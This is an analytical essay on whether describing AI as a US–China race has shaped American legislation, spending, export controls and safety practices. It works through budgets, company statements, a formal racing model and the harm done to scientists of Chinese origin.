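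Cautious politicians have a reason to take the China argument more seriously than voters do, because they can be blamed for the results of a policy in a way that someone answering a poll cannot. A legislator who votes for a safety law may get the blame if China later overtakes the United States, even if the law had nothing to do with it. If the law prevents an accident, its supporters may get little credit, because nobody can point to an accident that did not happen. A serious AI accident could reverse this incentive by making inaction look worse.

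Voters have also had other priorities. In September 2026, 38% of Americans named prices or inflation as the country's most important problem, according to Strength In Numbers' *Trump's approval hits a new low of 33% as Republicans sour* (2026). Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while those who did prefer a party were almost evenly divided. A legislator could therefore oppose a popular AI rule without much fear of losing votes to the other party. That may be changing, since many voters in the November election said AI and data centers had influenced them.

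These are reasons to expect legislators to be more receptive, but there is little direct evidence that they are. Abiri quotes a House Republican who said "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", but such statements can't settle the question, because a politician who already dislikes regulation has a reason to make them whether or not the race changed his or her mind. Legislators can also resist the argument when voters or state officials object strongly enough, as the Senate did when it removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

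## Whether the race framing has sped up AI development

AI was advancing quickly before anyone in Washington called it a race with China. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, with no obvious jump after 2017, when the race framing became common. This steady growth doesn't show whether the framing sped up AI development, which would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without it. Each year's increase costs far more than the last, so the framing might have helped to secure the funding.

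A convincing case that the race framing has sped up AI development needs evidence that the framing changed a decision, for example by leading Congress to approve money it would otherwise have refused. It also needs evidence that the decision relieved a shortage holding developers back, such as a lack of chips or electricity.

A speech about beating China is weak evidence that the race framing sped up a project if the project was already under way. In January 2025, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centers over four years. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI, but the money was private, and work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024.

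### Public money

The AI Now Institute calls the race with China perhaps the most productive argument for government funding of AI and chips. The largest result was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion for factories, as well as a 25% tax credit. Its supporters often talked about China. But a chip shortage had just shut down car factories, and the United States depended heavily on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, so Congress might have passed something similar without the race in AI.

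The CHIPS Act has probably done little to speed up AI so far, because chip factories take years to build. Intel won the largest grant, but the leading AI chips come mainly from the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020, before the act passed, and still makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. The act could matter much more if a war or blockade cut off that supply.

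The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in fiscal 2021 to $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024. Transformer reports that the defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI had cited China in pushing for the increase.

The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department) asks for $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, mostly under government ownership, $2.4 billion for secret AI projects, and $500 million for projects to help the military "stay ahead of our adversaries". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, an official justified new supercomputers by citing the White House's AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. The framing therefore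 influenced the request, although the department also argued that its existing chips were scattered and inefficient.

Congress has not provided the $46 billion. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November the Republican leader, John Thune, said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reported that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, has since acknowledged that reconciliation probably won't work, though he still hopes to find the money another way. Senate appropriators had already proposed moving $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. MeriTalk's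 *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular* lists the priorities as missile defense, drones and munitions.

The US government paid for most of the space race after Sputnik, but private companies spend far more than the government on AI. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

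| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for AI | Fiscal 2021 | $0.8 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI | Fiscal 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| CHIPS Act funding for the chip industry | Several years from 2022 | $52.7 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI infrastructure, not approved | From fiscal 2027 | $46 billion |
| Five companies' capital spending | January to September 2025 | About $280 billion |
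| Five companies' capital spending | January to September 2026 | $556.9 billion |

Most of the companies' money goes to AI, though some pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. In their latest quarter the five spent roughly $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). At that rate they spend as much as the Pentagon's AI request for 2024 in less than a day, and the $46 billion in under three weeks.

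A rough calculation shows how much time such a sum could save. If private spending doubles every year, adding a share *s* to it brings a given level of spending forward by

log₂(1 + *s*) years.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned 2026 spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. An additional $46 billion from the Pentagon would raise that by about 6%, a level the companies would reach on their own a month later. The one-month estimate is too high because it assumes that the Pentagon would spend all the money in one year and use it only to develop better models. The department wants much of the computing power for its own operations, including portable units for troops in the field.

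Extra public money could even slow private developers down if it bought chips they wanted. When suppliers can't keep up with demand, part of any extra spending goes toward higher prices. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and Meta attributed part of an earlier increase in its forecast to more expensive components.

### Permits, electricity and government customers

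Faster permits might help more than money would, because the richest companies have sometimes had more chips than they could power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his biggest problem was electricity, and that he might have chips in storage with nowhere to plug them in.

Presidents Biden and Trump have both used the race to justify building data centers faster. In January 2025 Biden ordered federal agencies to lease land for very large AI data centers. Trump replaced that order in July with one that speeds up federal environmental reviews for data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, roughly the demand of a small city. That October his energy secretary asked the agency that regulates electricity transmission to connect large data centers to the grid more quickly.

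Nobody seems to have measured how many months these orders have saved. Most data centers stand on private land, where state and local governments decide whether companies may build, and a federal order can't produce more gas turbines or transformers, which manufacturers have been struggling to supply. In 2024, before either order existed, Musk's xAI opened a huge data center in Memphis after about four months of work. It moved that quickly partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. Local residents and environmental groups said it was running them without the necessary permits.

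The framing may have more influence on local fights over data centers. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project has claimed that Chinese propaganda is meant to persuade Americans to stop building them, according to Transformer. If that argument leads a county board to approve a data center, the framing has sped up AI development. But many residents object to the noise and higher electricity bills, which a warning about China doesn't address.

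Government purchasing has mattered less. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar to win future customers, so those deals brought in almost no money. Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion, but it mainly helps the armed forces use data and AI models and does not train frontier models.

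Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a frontier developer can grow very fast without the military's business. In 2026 the Pentagon ended its contracts with the company, and officials labeled it a supply chain risk. Particle News' *anthropic files confidential s 1 as it eyes a possible ipo* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue nevertheless rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion within months. The company's difficulty was finding enough computing power for its customers.

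The framing has also saved developers some time by weakening rules. The revised version of the testing order that Trump postponed in May 2026 limits reviews to 30 days instead of 90, so a company that cooperates could release a model up to 60 days earlier. But many reviews might have ended well before 90 days.

### Whom American companies are racing

The companies' behavior mostly supports the claim by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, that the race to AGI is between American companies. Google declared an internal "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT. Three years later, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because Google's Gemini 3 was threatening ChatGPT, and told employees to put other projects aside. In July 2024, when investors asked about the cost of AI, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that spending too little was a much greater risk than spending too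 much.

The companies are also racing to go public. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cited analysts who thought being first could be decisive, because investors might not want to invest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

When companies explain their spending to shareholders, they mostly talk about customers and revenue. In a quarterly filing, Alphabet (2025) attributed its rising investment to the growth of its business and its AI products. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that the company's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta expected its Muse models to become highly profitable as they got cheaper to run. Fitzgerald, who tracks companies' calls with investors, counted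 no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told prospective shareholders that AI was a potential market of $26.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

These statements are better evidence than lobbying papers, because a company that misleads its investors can face lawsuits. They are still incomplete, because executives talk to shareholders about profits and to senators about China, and may not tell either group the whole truth.

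Investors' expectations of profit don't fully explain the spending either. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026 only 16% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital spending. The five companies were already spending more than their operations brought in. Executives seem more afraid of falling behind than their investors are. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was a bigger risk for Meta. If investors force a cut while politicians keep talking about China, that will be good evidence that the race framing wasn't keeping the spending up.

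In at least one clear case, a Chinese company made an American one move faster. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. American companies therefore do not race only one another. But Altman was responding to a good rival product, and OpenAI would have had the same commercial reason to hurry if DeepSeek had been French. The episode is evidence about the effect of Chinese competition, but provides little evidence about the effect of the race framing.

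The framing could still bring in private money indirectly. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner urged the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, which is less than the five largest spenders pay out in a day. The fund's investors may also care more about his prediction that AGI is near than about who builds it.

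Lenders might also accept more risk if they expected the federal government to rescue companies it considers vital to national security. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could help guarantee financing for AI chips, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Some investors may not believe him, but there is no good evidence that expectations of a rescue have lowered the companies' borrowing costs.

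### What export controls did to Chinese AI

The framing has had a larger effect on China through the export controls that began in 2022. People disagree about whether the controls held Chinese developers back or pushed them to become independent sooner. They could have done both, because a company can lose access to Nvidia's chips this year and have better Chinese ones five years from now.

Statements by Chinese developers are the best evidence that the controls slowed them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January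 2026 that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research while his team used most of its supply to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

These admissions are more believable because they were awkward for a government that likes to present the controls as futile, though a company that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment. The companies' spending also supports these admissions. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Beijing caused some of that shortage, since regulators were by then discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20.

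American supporters of the controls agree. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Liang's complaint is stronger evidence than Clark's remark because Anthropic benefits from the controls.

The shortage probably also changed what Chinese developers worked on. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for them to commit everything to ever larger models. This complicates the argument that China has chosen not to race to AGI, because the shortage may have partly forced that choice.

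Paul Triolo argues against the controls in The Cairo Review, citing DeepSeek's success and Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He writes that even Eric Schmidt, whose commission had wanted tighter controls, basically admits that they failed. The controls certainly gave Chinese chipmakers customers, because an AI company that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang wanted to sell more chips to China, which gave him a reason to overstate the drop, but there is little doubt that Nvidia's share fell.

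The effect on state funding is less clear, because Beijing was already paying for a chip industry. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, before the race framing existed, and a second of 204 billion yuan in 2019. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. It would have had about 300 billion if the increase from the second fund had been proportional to the increase from the first to the second. The remaining 44 billion yuan, roughly $6 billion, might be a response to the controls, though two earlier funds are too few to establish a trend.

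Chinese leaders had also come to fear dependence on American suppliers before the AI controls. In 2018 the United States temporarily banned sales of American parts to the telecommunications company ZTE for violating sanctions, which nearly put the company out of business. The Wire China notes that a major Party resolution in 2024 aimed to overcome such technological chokepoints. American restrictions therefore shaped Chinese policy, but there is no comparable evidence that American speeches about a race had a separate effect.

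DeepSeek's engineering is the usual example of how scarcity encouraged efficiency. It trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to satisfy the 2022 limits. DeepSeek explains in its technical report that it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15%, to manage communication. This was clever, but it used those units for work that faster connections would have made easier.

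DeepSeek probably did not need the export controls to become efficient. American companies were also cutting costs quickly, because cheaper models are more profitable. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, though he was defending the controls at the time. DeepSeek also published its methods, so if chip scarcity did lead to some of them, the controls may have helped American developers as well.

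The steady American lead can't settle the dispute. Highly effective export controls might have been expected to widen that lead, but China may have made up for part of the chip shortage through distillation and by renting chips abroad. Without the controls, China might have caught up completely.

### How strong the evidence is for each channel

In this table, "shown" means direct evidence of both a changed decision and an effect on speed. "Plausible" means the mechanism makes sense but nobody has measured the effect. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing or points the other way.

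| Channel | Judgment |
|---|---|
| CHIPS Act speeding up American AI | Unsupported so far; plausible in later years |
| Pentagon AI budgets speeding up frontier models | Unsupported |
| Faster permits and power connections | Plausible |
| Government purchasing | Unsupported for frontier developers |
| Weaker rules on testing before release | Plausible, by weeks at most for each model |
| The framing as a main cause of private spending | Unsupported |
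| Export controls holding back Chinese developers | Shown, but the size is uncertain |
| Export controls hastening China's chip program | Plausible, mainly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers |
| Export controls making Chinese developers more efficient | Plausible |
| American rhetoric increasing China's state funding | Unsupported |

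## Whether the race framing has distorted AI development

Even if the race framing has not made AI advance much faster, it could have changed how carefully companies build it, what they build it for and who does the work. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished three kinds of danger:

1. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it crowds out careful discussion and makes other countries look like enemies.
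2. An actual race gives developers a reason to neglect safety, and it makes conflict more likely.
3. If somebody wins, the winner may gain far too much power over everyone else.

Careless work at an AI company counts against the race framing only if talk of a race with China helped cause it. A company hurrying to beat an American competitor might be just as careless if nobody had ever mentioned China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about what could happen, and most of the evidence has appeared since.

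### How a race could make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race can push developers to take fewer precautions than they would like. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

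A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it would dislike the rival winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the trailing team considers cutting corners to win:

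1. It can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*.
2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so that is what cutting corners is worth to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*. Letting the leader win is therefore worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. It prefers to cut corners when *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

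The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's abilities. If *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is the same but *e* is 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

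The race framing could do harm in this model by raising *e*, since people who describe a Chinese victory as the end of freedom are expressing a strong aversion to it. It could also lead the leader to underestimate its lead, as Americans did with the missile gap. If *e* is 1 and the leader thinks it is ahead by 0.1 when it is actually ahead by 0.2, it will take half the precautions its lead allows. But the model also supports the argument for a longer lead on safety grounds, because a leader that is twice as far ahead can be twice as careful, up to complete safety.

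Armstrong and colleagues left governments out of their model, and a reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding a regulator. Suppose *d* is 0.2, *e* is 1, and a law requires a safety level of at least 0.5. If the law applies only to the leader, the trailing team can win with a safety level just under 0.3. If it applies to both, the trailing team can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win.

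| Dislike of a rival's victory (*e*) | Minimum safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Leader | 80% |
| 0.25 | None | Leader | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5, for the leader only | Trailing team | About 70% |
| 1 | 0.5, for both teams | Leader | 30% |

In this model, the China argument is therefore correct for a demanding rule that applies only to the leader, but not for a modest one, since a minimum of 0.2 would change nothing. The model is also a good argument for rules that apply to both countries, if each can check that the other is following them.

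In the model, however, checking can raise the risk of disaster if it reveals how capable each team is. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams behave most safely when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. If abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the chance of disaster for two teams is 50% when they know nothing about abilities and 67% on average when they know everything about them. A leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. Inspectors would avoid some of this problem if they verified precautions without revealing how advanced each project was.

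The model's assumptions are too simple for its percentages to apply to real companies. Nobody can say how many months of lead correspond to 0.2. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which may be wrong even for AGI, and that precautions always slow development. Another point in the LessWrong discussion was that developers have to make AI safe in some respects for it to be useful. Few people would consider a Chinese success as bad as human extinction, so an *e* of 1 is extreme. Armstrong and colleagues showed how a race could make developers careless, but their model doesn't establish whether one has.

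### Military urgency

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has explicitly accepted less safety in return for speed. In his January AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), he ranked the risks of delay above those of "imperfect alignment". The strategy requires AI suppliers to get their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

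This is the clearest case of an official using the race as a reason to take less care, but the strategy does not define "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson take it to mean AI that does not do what people intend. That is the usual meaning, though in a memorandum about bureaucratic delay it could partly mean disagreement between offices. The strategy also covers how the armed forces adopt AI, not how companies train their models.

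Hegseth's defenders can point out that delay kills people too, since a base without a working defense against drones is in danger however carefully the department is testing one. That is a good reason to speed up some tests but not to make a general rule, because the danger of an unreliable system depends on what it does. A program that picks targets can kill the wrong people if it makes an error, while one that schedules truck repairs wastes a day.

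The strategy also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led to its break with the Pentagon. The pressure to move fast came with pressure on a company to remove its own safeguards. The department could reply that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how a military uses its tools.

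Arbel and Tokson worry that military competition will also push commanders to hand over too many decisions to AI, because machines react faster than people. They cite drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But the war gave both countries a strong reason to build such drones, and they probably would have done so even if nobody in Washington had talked about a race.

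### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some AI companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities in its models, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

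Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a competitor was about to build a dangerous model without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to hold back any model until adequate safeguards were ready, partly because its competitors had made no such promise. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did too.

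These clauses are reasonable for some dangers. If anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks. The reasoning fails for loss of control. A second model that might escape its developer adds to the danger from the first, so a company can't justify being careless by pointing to a careless competitor.

None of the clauses mentions China, and either a Chinese or an American release could trigger them. Their existence also doesn't show that anyone has used them. OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, said the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead, because the company feared a race without enough time for precautions.

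### Rivalry between companies and between countries

The historian Niall Ferguson sees two simultaneous arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) draws a similar distinction between a military race and a corporate one. Most known cases of haste at AI companies belong to the corporate race.

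In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers, who once had months to examine a new OpenAI model, now sometimes had days. The people it spoke to blamed competition, and OpenAI's closest competitors at the time were American.

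Competition between companies can be just as harmful as competition between hostile countries, even if the companies dislike each other much less, when the leader is only slightly ahead. In the model, a lead of 0.05 with an *e* of 0.25 allows the same safety level, 0.2, as a lead of 0.2 with an *e* of 1. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so they could put one another under heavy pressure even without competition from China.

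Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argued that the race for the best AI, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely. But he also gave reasons to think that the industry paid little attention to ethics anyway. He cited an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional programmers responded to eleven ethical problems at work. Those who had seen their profession's code of ethics answered no differently from those who had not. If ordinary business pressure already leads companies to ignore such principles, talk about a race with China can do less additional harm.

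The framing can still make companies rush more by giving them an excuse. Arbel and Tokson call the race a convenient alibi for developers that neglect safety. Skipping a test to beat Google to market sounds selfish, but an executive can make it sound patriotic by saying the goal is to beat the Chinese Communist Party. The framing also helps companies resist laws that could make them all slow down together. This effect is easier to document than a direct effect on engineers because companies have made the race argument to legislators in public.

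### What developers build

Framing AI as a race might also steer money toward military systems and ever larger models and away from other uses of AI. Chatham House (2023) argued that this framing leads people to overvalue "raw scale" and overlook other signs of progress. It also warned that governments might treat ethical principles as a way to get ahead and drop them when they stopped helping.

Public spending fits this description fairly well. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI, while Congress gave the government's AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) up to $10 million. Some of that difference would exist without a race, however, because the military would still want AI and testing models costs much less than equipping troops.

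The Pentagon's current way of measuring success is more clearly a distortion. Hegseth's strategy ranks projects by speed and impact, and bases future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Officers therefore have a reason to add AI to an exercise whether or not it helps, and usage figures will make the result look like success.

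Private developers spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does, and the race framing explains much less of what they build. DeepMind set out to build general AI in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, before many people in Washington spoke of a race with China. The companies make most of their money from ordinary customers, such as programmers and office workers, so they already have a strong reason to make AI useful outside the military.

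The race framing doesn't always favor frontier development over wider adoption, either. One of the seven projects in Hegseth's strategy gives commercial AI models to his department's three million military and civilian staff, and the White House's AI Action Plan encourages adoption throughout the economy.

### Scientists of Chinese origin

The wider rivalry with China has done measurable harm to American science, although most of the evidence comes from fields other than AI. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Almost 90% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than spying. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute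 of Technology, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative a month later.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. *Science* reported in 2023 that the NIH had investigated 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, by Ruixue Jia and three co-authors, examines how the investigations affected scientists who had not been accused. It compares American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the others, especially when the study accounted for the quality of their papers. The decline was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money.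 Because both groups had foreign collaborators, a general problem with international research, such as pandemic border closures, is a less likely explanation.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to help the United States lead in science and technology. Frightened or angry professors may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high.

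The same team found from publication records that the number of experienced scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose by 75% after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The China Initiative was not the only cause, because Chinese universities were also offering better jobs and the pandemic kept many people away from their families.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program between 2016 and 2019. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. It also estimated that hostility toward China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

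AI would suffer badly from a similar loss. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. But the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in America in 2019 were still there in 2025. High pay and the best computers may have outweighed the hostility. The Carnegie study covered only people who had already settled in the country, so it leaves out students who never came.

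Defenders of investigations can point to real theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese companies. Google's records linked him to the files. Such evidence is a much better basis for an investigation than a scientist's ancestry or a joint paper with a researcher in Shanghai.

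These studies measure the effects of a rivalry that involved trade, the military and the theft of ordinary industrial secrets as well as AI. They show the harm that suspicion of China can do, but not how much of the suspicion came from talk about AI.

### What Americans believe about China

Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an AI race revives old prejudices against Asians. She followed news coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily alerts and selected articles to read closely. Many, she writes, presented the contest as a clash between two civilizations with opposite natures. She traces this idea, which would make negotiation largely pointless if true, to the political scientist Samuel Huntington.

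She also compares the coverage to the fear of Japan in the 1980s. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japanese carmakers for lost jobs, two white men in the Detroit area beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. McInerney thinks the China Initiative repeated the mistake of treating Chinese Americans as extensions of a foreign power.

McInerney chose articles that seemed relevant, so her work can show what this kind of coverage looks like but not how common it is. People can also criticize the Chinese government without prejudice against Chinese people, many of whom have suffered under it. Her argument is most useful for distinguishing warnings about what the Communist Party might do with AI, which depend on evidence about the Party, from warnings about how "the Chinese" think, which usually depend on a stereotype.

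The race framing can also make people careless with facts. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government spending alone, which is hard to compare because much of China's is secret. Private investment, which is much larger, was overwhelmingly American. A legislator who remembered only Wang's figure would have wrongly concluded that China was spending more overall.

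Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, people who want money or a change in the law have little reason to check their claims about China.

### Cooperation and advocates of safety in China

When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project suggested that Sanders was falling for Chinese propaganda against data centers. Experts interviewed for Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* called it far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving opposition to the centers. They said Chinese state media tend to exploit arguments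 that Americans are already having.

Such attacks make it riskier to talk to Chinese researchers, but they have not stopped the two governments from talking to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote at the time that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within weeks, he announced plans in Beijing for a joint protocol on the most powerful models.

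The framing may also have weakened people in China who want stricter rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is plausible, because their opponents can ask why Beijing should restrain its companies when Washington will not, just as American opponents of regulation point to China.

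But it is one remark, which Sacks passed on to a journalist, and later events don't obviously support it. Chinese advocates of safety may have had a harder time after the Action Plan, but that September China began requiring labels on AI-generated material, and its regulators published a revised safety framework that discussed the risk of people losing control of AI.

### Whether the framing fulfils itself

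Many critics think that talk of a race could create one. The essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* argue that the framing's accuracy matters less than its ability to come true. Arbel and Tokson explain this with the security dilemma, a concept from international relations in which one country builds up its strength to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. Each country then sees the other's investment as proof that it was right to worry.

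The first half of this process has happened. American officials restricted sales of advanced chips to China partly because they feared losing a race to AGI, and China responded. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead Beijing to look for leverage. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking machines. But both governments suspended these measures that autumn after Trump met Xi, so the escalation could still be reversed.

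The evidence is much weaker for the critics' larger claim that China will respond by racing to AGI. In July 2017, before most of the American talk of a race, China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, so the talk can't explain that ambition. A month after the American AI Action Plan, the Chinese government published its AI+ Initiative, which focused on diffusion rather than AGI. This suggests that Beijing doesn't simply copy American goals, though it is not a perfect test because officials had been preparing the initiative for some time. The more ambitious guidelines of October 2026 and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion could be signs of a slower response, or Chinese officials may just have noticed how fast AI was improving.

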